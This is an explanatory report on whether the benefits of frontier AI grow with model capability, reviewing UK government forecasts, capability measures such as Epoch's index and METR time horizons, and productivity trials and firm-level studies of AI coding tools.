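# Whether the benefits of frontier AI grow as the systems become more capable

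## The forecast and what would count as evidence for it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, which can write, program, analyse data and answer questions in many fields. The term excludes models built for one kind of problem, such as forecasting the weather or predicting protein structures. People who fund, regulate or buy frontier AI commonly expect it to do more good as it improves, and the British government stated this expectation in writing in October 2023.

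In *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, the UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, judged the opportunities and benefits of frontier AI "highly likely to grow in impact and scope as systems become more capable". It had reviewed published research and consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 through advice, workshops and comments on drafts. The paper's acknowledgements list university researchers alongside staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that build frontier AI. The hopes that came up repeatedly were progress on climate, health, education and wellbeing, and productivity gains that drive economic growth.

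The paper offered little more support for the forecast than that. It was about risk, and the office noted twice that opportunities were not its focus. The office gave no measure of benefit and named no result that would count against the forecast. It mentioned very early evidence of productivity gains among skilled workers, but advised caution until other researchers had replicated them. It also said that the opportunities a model offers depend on its capabilities and on how people use it, which matters for everything below.

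In June 2026, the Government Office for Science returned to the subject with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which sets out five possible futures. The office states that capabilities "will continue to increase" but, more cautiously, that AI "could" deliver widespread positive impacts. It does, however, expect AI to become the main source of continued productivity growth in the UK, and adoption to rise at an uneven speed. About one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did.

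For each scenario, the office scored capability and adoption from 1 to 5, relative to what it thinks plausible for 2030, and described what happens to economic growth.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Effect on UK growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | Modest uplift |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | Considerable uplift |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | Boom |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | Growth falls |
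| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | Rapid growth, with the gains mostly at the top |

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy assume equally capable models but reach opposite outcomes. In Transformation Economy, AI mostly replaces workers, their spending drops, and much of the profit goes to companies abroad. Healthcare still improves in that scenario, so whether AI helps or harms depends on what one measures. The scenarios are invented, the office attaches no probabilities to them, and they are not evidence of what will happen. They do show that the office no longer treats capability as enough to determine the outcome. It generally assumed that better models bring wider adoption, but acknowledged that legal, organisational and cultural barriers could prevent this.

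### Three claims that sound alike

The forecast is that the benefits of frontier AI rise because the models become more capable. Evidence for two weaker claims, that AI brings benefits and that these benefits rise over time, is easily mistaken for support.

Suppose 100 people in a company each save ten minutes a day with an AI model, for a total of 1,000 minutes. A year later, the model is cheaper, 300 people use it, and each saves fifteen minutes because they have learned which jobs to give it. The company now saves 4,500 minutes a day with the same model. Something like this has happened on a large scale. According to the Government Office for Science, ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI released better models, prices fell, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and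 run, gave users another cheap option. No one could tell from the total benefit how much of its growth came from better models.

To isolate the effect of capability, a researcher has to change the model and keep everything else the same. The cleanest way is a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to use a tool or not, or to use one version or another, so that differences in their results can be attributed to the tool. Most trials of AI compare people who have it with people who do not, which tests only whether AI brings benefits. Testing the forecast requires at least two models of different capability. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot of this kind. METR gave researchers either an older or a newer model for the same task, and those with the newer one worked about 1.8 times as fast.

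Such a design can also miss part of the effect. If people give a better model work they would never have trusted to its predecessor, the extra use is itself a result of capability, but a trial on one fixed task cannot measure it. The office forecast growth in "impact and scope", so testing the forecast requires separate checks of whether each task yields a larger gain and whether people can use AI for more kinds of task.

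### How benefit might vary with capability

If better models do bring larger benefits, how much larger depends on how benefit rises with capability. The simplest possibility is that the two rise in proportion. For example, each ten-point rise on some capability scale might save a clerk another six minutes of an hour-long job.

The gain may instead level off. A report might need 40 minutes of writing and 20 minutes of waiting for a manager's approval. A model that doubles the speed of writing cuts the total from 60 minutes to 40. Doubling the speed again brings it to 30, and a further doubling to 25. No model can bring it below 20, because AI does not speed up the approval, which is the bottleneck. Economists describe the same problem for whole industries using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When the elasticity is below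 one, the slow tasks hold back the total.

Benefit can also stay flat until capability crosses a threshold. This is a real possibility for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. If a job has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the whole job without a mistake in 11% of attempts (0.8 to the tenth power). That rises to 35% of attempts at 90% accuracy per step, 60% at 95%, and 90% at 99%. A firm that will delegate the job only at a 90% success rate gets no benefit until accuracy per step reaches about 99%.

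Finally, benefit can fall as a model becomes more capable, because users may check its work less. For example, if a model errs in 10 cases out of 100 and a wary user checks every answer and catches nine of the errors, one is missed. If its successor errs in only four cases, but the user has come to trust it, checks little and catches only one, three are missed. The UK government paper listed overreliance among the risks of future systems but did not connect it to the forecast about benefits.

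Benefits could grow in proportion to capability, or their growth could flatten as capability rises. Anyone who plans for proportional growth will badly overestimate the benefits if it flattens. Telling the two patterns apart requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal increases in capability, and such a scale is hard to build.

### Measuring capability

Capability here means what a model can do when someone tests it, as distinct from what people achieve with it. The usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. Benchmarks wear out: according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, models tend to reach the top of one within one to three years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat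 different papers. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and finds the values that best fit all the known results through a curve of this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The factor a sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. With a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, the expected score is 50% for a model with a capability of 150, 88% at 160 and 98% at 170. The first ten-point gain in capability adds 38 percentage points to the score and the second adds only 10, so scores on one benchmark can level off while capability keeps rising.

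On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 when Lee broke down its score in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have since overtaken it. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 166 does not mean 11% more capability than a score of 150.

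A single capability score is defensible because models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports an average rank correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks. But a single score still hides many differences between domains. Lee showed that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software, 164 to 167. Humans fit a single scale even less well than models do. Most people do nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on specialist science questions, while many models show the reverse. For that reason, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four.

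METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed human experts and ran AI models on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve relating each model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and took the point where it crosses 50% as the horizon. They put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress has since quickened. The Government Office for Science cites METR figures of about 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026, a doubling roughly every three months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported further rapid gains in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving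 rapidly*, and found that these gains were becoming harder to measure.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. Early in 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test contained few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take humans. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

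Equal multiples of the time horizon also represent unequal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that thirty-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A graph of benefit against time horizon could bend for this reason alone. Comparing two named models on the same work avoids the problem but shows little about the shape of the whole curve.

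Some studies use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a stand-in for capability. This measure is convenient, but it tracks capability less well now that so much improvement comes from refinements after the main training run.

All these measures lean towards work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear speed-up on three of four measures, all three of which draw heavily on programming and mathematics. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved two to three times as fast as others. Judgement has improved more slowly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong gave tasks from Epoch AI's own work to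 six models, including the two at the top of the institute's index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. If pupils gain nothing from a model with a higher score, the reason may be that the model is no better at teaching.

### Measuring benefit

Benefit has no common unit, and at each level there is a convenient figure that can rise while the benefit does not.

| Level | What to measure | Convenient substitute |
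|---|---|---|
| Single task | Time taken at equal quality, with errors counted | Users' own guesses of time saved |
| Firm | Finished output or sales per hour worked | Drafts, messages or lines of code |
| Economy | Labour productivity, total factor productivity | Spending on AI |
| Science | Findings that hold up, inventions that work | Number of papers |
| Health | Survival, illness, symptoms | Accuracy on test cases |
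| Wellbeing | Mood and life satisfaction over months | Hours spent with an app |
| Education | What pupils can later do without AI | Marks for work done with AI |
| Climate | Emissions avoided, less those AI causes | Savings that companies announce |

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital together, so it rises when the same inputs yield more. The distinction matters because a country can raise output per hour just by buying more machines, including data centres.

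Productivity gains may shrink between individual tasks and the firm, and between the firm and the economy. If programmers write code 50% faster and their firm ships 10% more software, the pass-through, or the share of the task-level gain that appears as extra output, is one fifth. The Government Office for Science cites studies that found gains of up to 56% on certain tasks, but considers it uncertain whether, and when, these gains will appear in firms or the economy.

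The timing of the benefits also makes the forecast hard to test. Many economists expect AI to be a general-purpose technology like electricity, which spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The benefits of electric motors took decades to arrive because factories had to be rearranged first. If AI follows that course, a few years of flat national statistics are weak evidence against the forecast. A trial in which practised users get no more benefit from a much better model than from a weaker one would be stronger evidence, at least for the task it covers.

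## Measuring whether better models save workers more time

The forecast is easiest to check on a single task, because a researcher can time the work and ask experts to grade it. The most informative design is a randomised trial of several models, from weak to strong, because if results improve steadily with model strength, the models are the most likely cause.

Few researchers have tested whether better models save workers more time. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* summarises 19 studies of AI in particular tasks and jobs up to March 2026, and almost all of them compare work with AI to work without it. Most later trials do the same. In *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, Klier (2026) asked 128 knowledge workers at an industrial company to complete three tasks with or without generative AI. Those with AI completed all three tasks faster. AI improved the quality of their work when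 they packaged existing knowledge or created something new, but reduced it when they had to acquire knowledge.

Comparing such trials by date does not isolate the effect of better models, because the people and the tasks change too. In the studies that Imas collects, Peng and colleagues found in 2023 that programmers finished a small web server 55.8% faster with an early coding assistant than without it. Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that programmers with much better tools took 19% longer than they did without AI. This difference does not show that better models slow programmers down, because Peng's programmers wrote a short program from scratch, while Becker's worked on large projects that they already knew well.

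### Merali's two experiments

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has twice randomly assigned people to different models. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), he recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. They translated one text without help, to measure their skill, and then five more with one of 13 models or with none. Each text took about ten minutes. Translators earned $10 for the whole set, plus $2 for each text that received an average score of at least 6 out of 7 from three professional graders.

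Access to any model cut the average translation time from 601 seconds to 414. Each tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut the time by a further 12.3% and raised grades by a quarter of a point. Translators who had been slow on the first text saved 21.1% per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for the faster ones. These results are the clearest experimental support for the forecast at the level of a single task. However, translation is among the occupations most exposed to AI, and a good machine draft may need hardly any further work.

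A year later, Merali (2025) extended the design to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers in a second paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. The 13 models ranged from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Participants needed at least a year's experience and a salary above $40,000, and the screening survey excluded about 90% of applicants. Their tasks took 26 minutes on average and included interpreting the results of a statistical test, evaluating contracts with suppliers and building a project chart in a spreadsheet.

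Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if it scored at least 5 out of 7. The graders had more than five years' experience in the field. Each participant used the assigned model through a website that recorded this use, and practised with the model before starting.

Merali found that each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%. On tasks that required only analysis and writing, the reduction was 10.7% a year. On tasks that also required tools, such as spreadsheets and email, it was 4.8%, too small to distinguish from zero. A tenfold increase in training compute cut time by about 6%, but not statistically significantly (p ≈ 0.31). If compute made no difference, an effect at least this large would still appear by chance in about 31% of such experiments.

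Merali also divided the yearly gain of roughly 8.3 percentage points between compute and algorithms. Training compute grew about sixfold a year over the period, which accounts for 4.8 points at 6% per tenfold increase. Merali attributed the remaining 3.5 points to better algorithms, a category that includes improvements in model design, software and users' own learning. The paper puts the split at roughly 56% for compute and 44% for algorithms.

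### What the 8% figure includes

The figure of 8% a year is less certain than it looks because it may mix the benefit of having any model with the benefit of having a better one. Merali dated each model by how many months after ChatGPT's November 2022 release it came out. Participants without AI had no model to date, so Merali placed them at month zero and included them in the same calculation.

Suppose a task takes people 25 minutes without AI and 22 minutes with it, whichever model they use. If a study plots three groups of equal size, one without AI at month 0 and two with AI at months 12 and 24, the best-fitting straight line falls by 1.5 minutes a year. That looks like annual progress of about 6%, although the newer model saves no more time than the older one.

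Merali's calculations using training compute exclude people who worked without AI, which reduces the task-time sample from 473 to 316. The gains shrink or disappear in this smaller sample.

| Outcome | Change per year of model progress, people without AI included | Change per tenfold increase in compute, AI users only |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 8% less | 6% less, not significant |
| Base pay per minute | $0.23 more | $0.12 more, not significant |
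| Grade on analytical tasks | 0.38 points higher | 0.03 points lower, not significant |

The columns do not measure quite the same thing, since a newer model can be better without having used more compute. But at sixfold growth a year, compute increases tenfold in only about 15 months, so real yearly progress should show up to some extent in the right-hand column. It may have done so for time, where Merali's standard errors imply a 95% interval from 16% less time to 6% more, which is consistent with a useful gain or with none. For grades, the upward trend probably reflects little more than the gap between people with AI and people without it. An analysis of time against release date among AI users alone would settle the matter, but the tables do not include one.

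The split between compute and algorithms has the same weakness. Merali subtracted a figure for AI users from a figure that includes people without AI, so the share attributed to algorithms may include part of the benefit of having any model. Another error inflates the share attributed to compute. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a calculation based only on compute attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute. These errors have opposite effects, and nobody can tell from the published figures which is larger.

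The contrast between analytical tasks and tasks with tools also depends on how the data are analyzed. After Merali adjusted for participants' backgrounds and their familiarity with AI, the yearly reductions were about 10% for both, although the reduction for tasks with tools remained statistically insignificant. Among AI users alone, extra compute helped no more with analytical tasks than with the others. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that better models help only with analysis.

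Even the measured benefit of having any model depends on the metric. Participants with AI finished only 6% sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, yet Merali reported that they earned 81% more per minute. Very fast workers have a large effect on average pay per minute. If two people each take 25 minutes over a $15 job, they earn $0.60 a minute. If AI lets one finish in 10 minutes while the other takes 35, the average time falls by only 10%, but average pay per minute rises by 61%. The 81% figure is also adjusted for profession and task, whereas the unadjusted averages of $0.98 and $1.47 differ by 50%. Merali based an estimate for the whole US economy on the 81% figure.

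Other features of the experiment probably hid part of the gain. Participants could use the models only through a chat window with limited access to tools, so they had to move information to and from their spreadsheets themselves, even when a model could have operated the spreadsheet. The tasks took between 20 and 60 minutes, and much of that time went to reading instructions, which no model speeds up. Participants also had only one practice attempt, which gave them little time to discover what a stronger model could do. The experiment is a fair test of chatbots up to 2025 on short office tasks, but we can't infer much from it about agents that work for hours.

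### The ceiling on quality

On the analytical tasks in Merali's study, people working alone scored an average of 3.52 out of 7, and people working with a model averaged 4.34. Models working alone improved by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best ones averaged above 6. But people working with a model averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had.

Participants with a weak model improved considerably on its answers, which scored only about 3.3 to 3.7, but those with the strongest models handed in work that scored about one point lower than the model's own answers. The finished work showed no benefit from several years of progress, even though participants with the strongest models had better answers available in the chat window.

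Merali's explanation is that people can improve only on work slightly better than their own, and pull anything much better back towards their own level. Participants may also have stopped once the work seemed good enough, since a score of 7 paid no more than a 5. But that cannot fully explain the result, because the average score of 4.3 was too low to earn the bonus. Many participants could have doubled their pay by submitting the model's answer unchanged, so they either failed to recognise how good it was or never asked for a complete answer. They may also have feared a penalty. Merali withheld pay from the worst submissions, which typically ignored the instructions or showed "evidence of bot usage", and participants who expected such a rule had reason to rewrite the model's text. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

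It is also unclear how flat the ceiling is. The 95% interval for assisted grades runs from a fall of 0.33 points per tenfold increase in compute to a rise of 0.27. That rules out a gain as large as the models' own improvement of 0.51 points, but not the gain of 0.25 points that Merali had measured among translators, whose work did get better with better models. One possible reason for the difference is that translators can compare a draft with the original line by line, while consultants may find it much harder to tell whether a market analysis is sound. If so, quality should keep rising with capability wherever people can easily check the result.

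### Handing over the whole task

If human involvement limits quality, a firm could give the whole task to an agent and use the result unedited. On Merali's analytical tasks, this would have raised the average grade from 4.3 to about 6 with the best models. However, the instructions for those tasks included everything the model needed.

Researchers have since tested models alone on a much wider range of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. According to Epoch AI, an expert ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, such as spreadsheets or presentations, one by a model and one by a human professional. *GDPval* reports that the performance of frontier models is rising roughly in a straight line over time and that the best ones are approaching the quality of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. This is good evidence that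 models are becoming more capable at work people pay for. But Epoch AI notes that each task starts from a written prompt, sometimes with reference files. Somebody has therefore already decided what the client needs.

Agents do less well on longer jobs in banking, consulting and law. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that the best model in June 2026 succeeded on the first attempt at 49.6% of tasks on APEX-Agents, a test of such work by the company Mercor. Claude Fable 5 scored 45.0%, GPT-5.5 38.4% and the earlier GPT-5.4 36.0%, each with a margin of error of about four points. Passing a test is also easier than satisfying an employer. METR's research notes report a March 2026 finding that the people in charge of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a benchmark's automated tests. The leading models of November 2026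 also fell short of the standard that Hong applied at Epoch AI.

An agent can save its user time even if it sometimes fails. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 15 minutes. If the result is not good enough, the person does the whole job by hand. At a success rate of 25%, the average job still takes an hour, so the agent saves no time. At 50% it takes 45 minutes, and at 90% it takes 21. The time saved grows steadily with the success rate, but even with a perfect agent, instructing and checking still take 15 minutes.

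In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers rated models' answers to tasks from the labour market, yielding about 60,000 observations. When a task took a human ten times as long, the odds of an acceptable answer fell by only about a quarter. At that rate, a model that succeeded at 60% of half-hour tasks would succeed at about 53% of five-hour tasks. This suggests that as models improve, they get gradually better at short and long tasks together, at least where one written answer can complete the job.

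When workers delegate a task to AI, someone still has to judge the result, and quality can fall if they judge it badly or too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where staff could take over conversations from an AI agent. Service became faster both in the conversations that the agent was eligible to handle and in those reserved for staff, but quality fell in the first group and rose in the second. Because the experiment compared staff with and without the agent, it doesn't show whether a more capable agent would have avoided the loss of quality.

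Judgement may improve with practice, though not for everyone. In a three-month trial with patent attorneys, Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* found that routine use of AI improved the work of junior and senior lawyers alike. Senior lawyers who had used it also showed better judgement afterwards than those who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain in skill, and more of them scored either very well or very poorly. A firm that hands its work to agents may therefore depend more on experienced staff to catch mistakes, even if each of them spends less time on a task.

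### METR's trials with experienced programmers

Assigned tasks leave out much of what makes real work slow, such as fitting a change into a large system that others depend on. METR therefore let programmers bring their own work. According to Imas, METR's first trial involved 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and modify. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task.

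In this trial, which ran from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The sample was small and the developers knew their code unusually well, so the slowdown is weak evidence about programmers in general. Their error in judging their own speed is relevant beyond this trial because many claims about rising benefits rely on people's own estimates.

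METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 others. In a February update, METR (2026) said it could not get a reliable answer. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Better models may not explain all of the change from 19% more time in the first study to 18% less in the second, because the developers had also gained experience with AI and the tasks they submitted had changed.

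Better AI had begun to make the experiment less reliable. Developers increasingly refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and the lower pay of $50 an hour instead of $150 probably made recruitment harder still. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The data therefore lacked the tasks on which AI would save the most time, and METR considers its estimates likely to understate the benefit. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

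*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an overall speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks that developers, before knowing whether they could use AI, had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers evidently had some idea of where AI would help, which makes the missing tasks a more serious problem.

METR has since tried other ways to measure the gain. METR (2026) tried to estimate time savings from one month of coding-agent sessions by seven of its technical staff, all using one tool. Amy Deng, who wrote the study, offered the method as a way to find an upper bound. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, because AI can speed up work that has little value. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice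 as valuable in March 2026. This rise fits the forecast, but the estimates rely on memory and on the kind of self-assessment that had misled the developers METR had studied.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued from this increase in output that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa, 2026). The argument depends on a line of code being worth as much and doing as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

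### Comparing models directly in 2026

METR had proposed giving everyone the same task as one remedy, and its November 2026 pilot did so. It also gave every participant a model, so nobody had to work without AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, hence the speed-up of 1.8 times.

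That is a 45% reduction in time between two models released only months apart, far more than Merali's 8% a year. The working conditions differed from Merali's in almost every way that favours a strong model. The task was long and technical, and anyone could measure success by running the program. It was also a task in AI research, where Kinniment and colleagues have documented rapid gains by models working alone. The pilot shows that a better model can save skilled people a great deal of time on such a task, but it tested only one task, so it cannot show how common such savings are. Working 1.8 times as fast also doesn't necessarily produce 1.8 times the improvement. If most of the possible improvement comes in the first few hours, people with the better model may finish the day only slightly ahead.

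In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers who had been using it went back to older models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. This let Yining Hua of Harvard compare the models in ordinary work by studying the developers' merged work, meaning the code changes that projects accepted. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about Hua's paper, the downgrade barely changed the rate of merged work. Five other model upgrades in 2026 didn't reliably raise it either, whereas first adopting a coding agent had raised it far more.

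The developers did not choose to lose the model, so the comparison avoids much of the selection bias METR faced. Similarity between the two models also seems unlikely to explain the result, since Fable 5 led Mercor's software-engineering test by 20 points at its release. If the result holds up, it is the strongest evidence so far against assuming that each better model brings a proportionate benefit. But the evidence is observational and covers a narrow group over a short period, when developers may have been finishing work they had begun with Fable 5.

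Hua's result and METR's can both be true. Developers with a better model may finish each change sooner and spend the saved time on harder problems, or stop work earlier, without merging more changes. Their code may also wait for a colleague to approve it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) identifies code review as a bottleneck for firms that adopt coding agents.

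## Checking whether faster tasks raise a firm's output

Writing code faster helps a firm only after someone has approved the code and customers can use it. Researchers estimate pass-through, the share of the gain that reaches customers, by following the same work from first draft to finished product and measuring AI's effect at each stage. Nearly all the evidence comes from software, because the systems programmers use to store and share code record every stage.

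Researchers also need to estimate what would have happened without AI. The usual method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in firms' output rather than levels. Suppose an early adopter goes from 100 to 130 finished features a year, while a firm that adopts later goes from 50 to 60 over the same period. The first grew by 30% and the second by 20%, which leaves ten percentage points that AI might explain. This assumes that both firms would have grown at the same rate without AI. The comparison is misleading if early adopters were already growing faster, or if firms tend to buy AI just when they are about to expand for other reasons.

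### Early and late adopters among 718 firms

Chen and Stratton applied this method to 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the work of engineering teams. Their data cover about 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, assigned tasks and calendar meetings. They argue that early and late adopters are comparable because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer in some firms than in others, for reasons that have little to do with growth. The method removes fixed differences between firms, such as one always being quicker than another, but a firm that speeds up both its purchasing and its software development in the same year could still distort the comparison.

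They estimated separate effects for AI assistants, which suggest code as a programmer works, and for agents. A commit is a saved change to the code, and a pull request is a larger set of changes that a programmer submits for review.

| Outcome | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 12% more, not significant | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more, not significant | 23% more |
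| Completed tasks and projects | Slightly more, not significant | Slightly more, not significant; 12% at most |

A task counted as complete only once its code was in use. With agents, the data rule out a rise in completed work of more than 12%, so somewhere between none and about two fifths of the 30% gain in code carried through to completed work. Firms could have completed the same number of tasks but made each one larger, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task. They found no change in the average predicted time.

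Firms could also have used the gain to cut costs by producing the same software with fewer people. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in engineers. If a firm kept its output constant with 13.8% fewer engineers, output per engineer would rise by 16%, so the upper limit on the rise in output per engineer is looser than the limit on the rise in output.

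The main obstacle was code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. More code alone would explain the longer queues, but not obviously the larger share needing revision. Some of the code was probably worse or harder to understand. If so, a more capable model could ease the bottleneck by writing code that needs less correction, but a model that only writes faster would make the bottleneck worse.

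### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed individual developers instead of firms. They studied more than 100,000 users of GitHub, where many programmers store and share their code, and compared three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone until a task is done. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because a developer who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

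Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The gains shrank at later stages of development. Developers who had adopted all three produced about 17 times as many lines of code, 2.5 times as many pull requests and 1.5 times as many projects, but only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users install.

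Pass-through was therefore about one sixth when measured from commits to releases, but below 2% when measured from lines of code. The results differ this much because AI can easily produce long code, and a line of it may do less than a line written by a person. Pass-through measured from lines of code will nearly always look very low.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at that next stage grows by a factor of

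[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor substitute for review. If θ is one half, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%, and unlimited code would raise it by the same 26%.

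The formula holds human effort fixed, but a real firm could move programmers from writing to reviewing. The formula also implies that AI raises final output more when it enters the process later, because the gain has fewer stages to pass through. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, while an autonomous agent can prepare a whole pull request. A more capable model could therefore raise pass-through by taking over later stages, even if it writes code no faster than an earlier one.

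So far, autonomous agents seem to have added almost nothing to releases, although they added 40 percentage points to commits. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and supervised agents raised them by 20%, which accounts for the total increase of 30%. Autonomous agents were the newest tools, so developers may not have had time to turn the extra code into releases.

Releasing more software brings little benefit if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a software download site. The number of new applications rose overall after mid-2025, though hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. The additional applications may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, and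 the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that firms write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where AI may have been more valuable.

### A company that doubled its code submissions

Some firms have got much more code through review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year, and the company put no limit on spending for AI tools. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 later in the study, or 2.09 times as many.

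AI may not explain all of that increase. When the researchers compared each developer before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same month, they estimated an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase came for everyone at once in early 2026, and could reflect better models, other changes at the company, or both. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and other statistical methods gave smaller effects.

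The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. These checks make it unlikely that developers simply gamed the target, but they don't show that the additional code was useful to customers.

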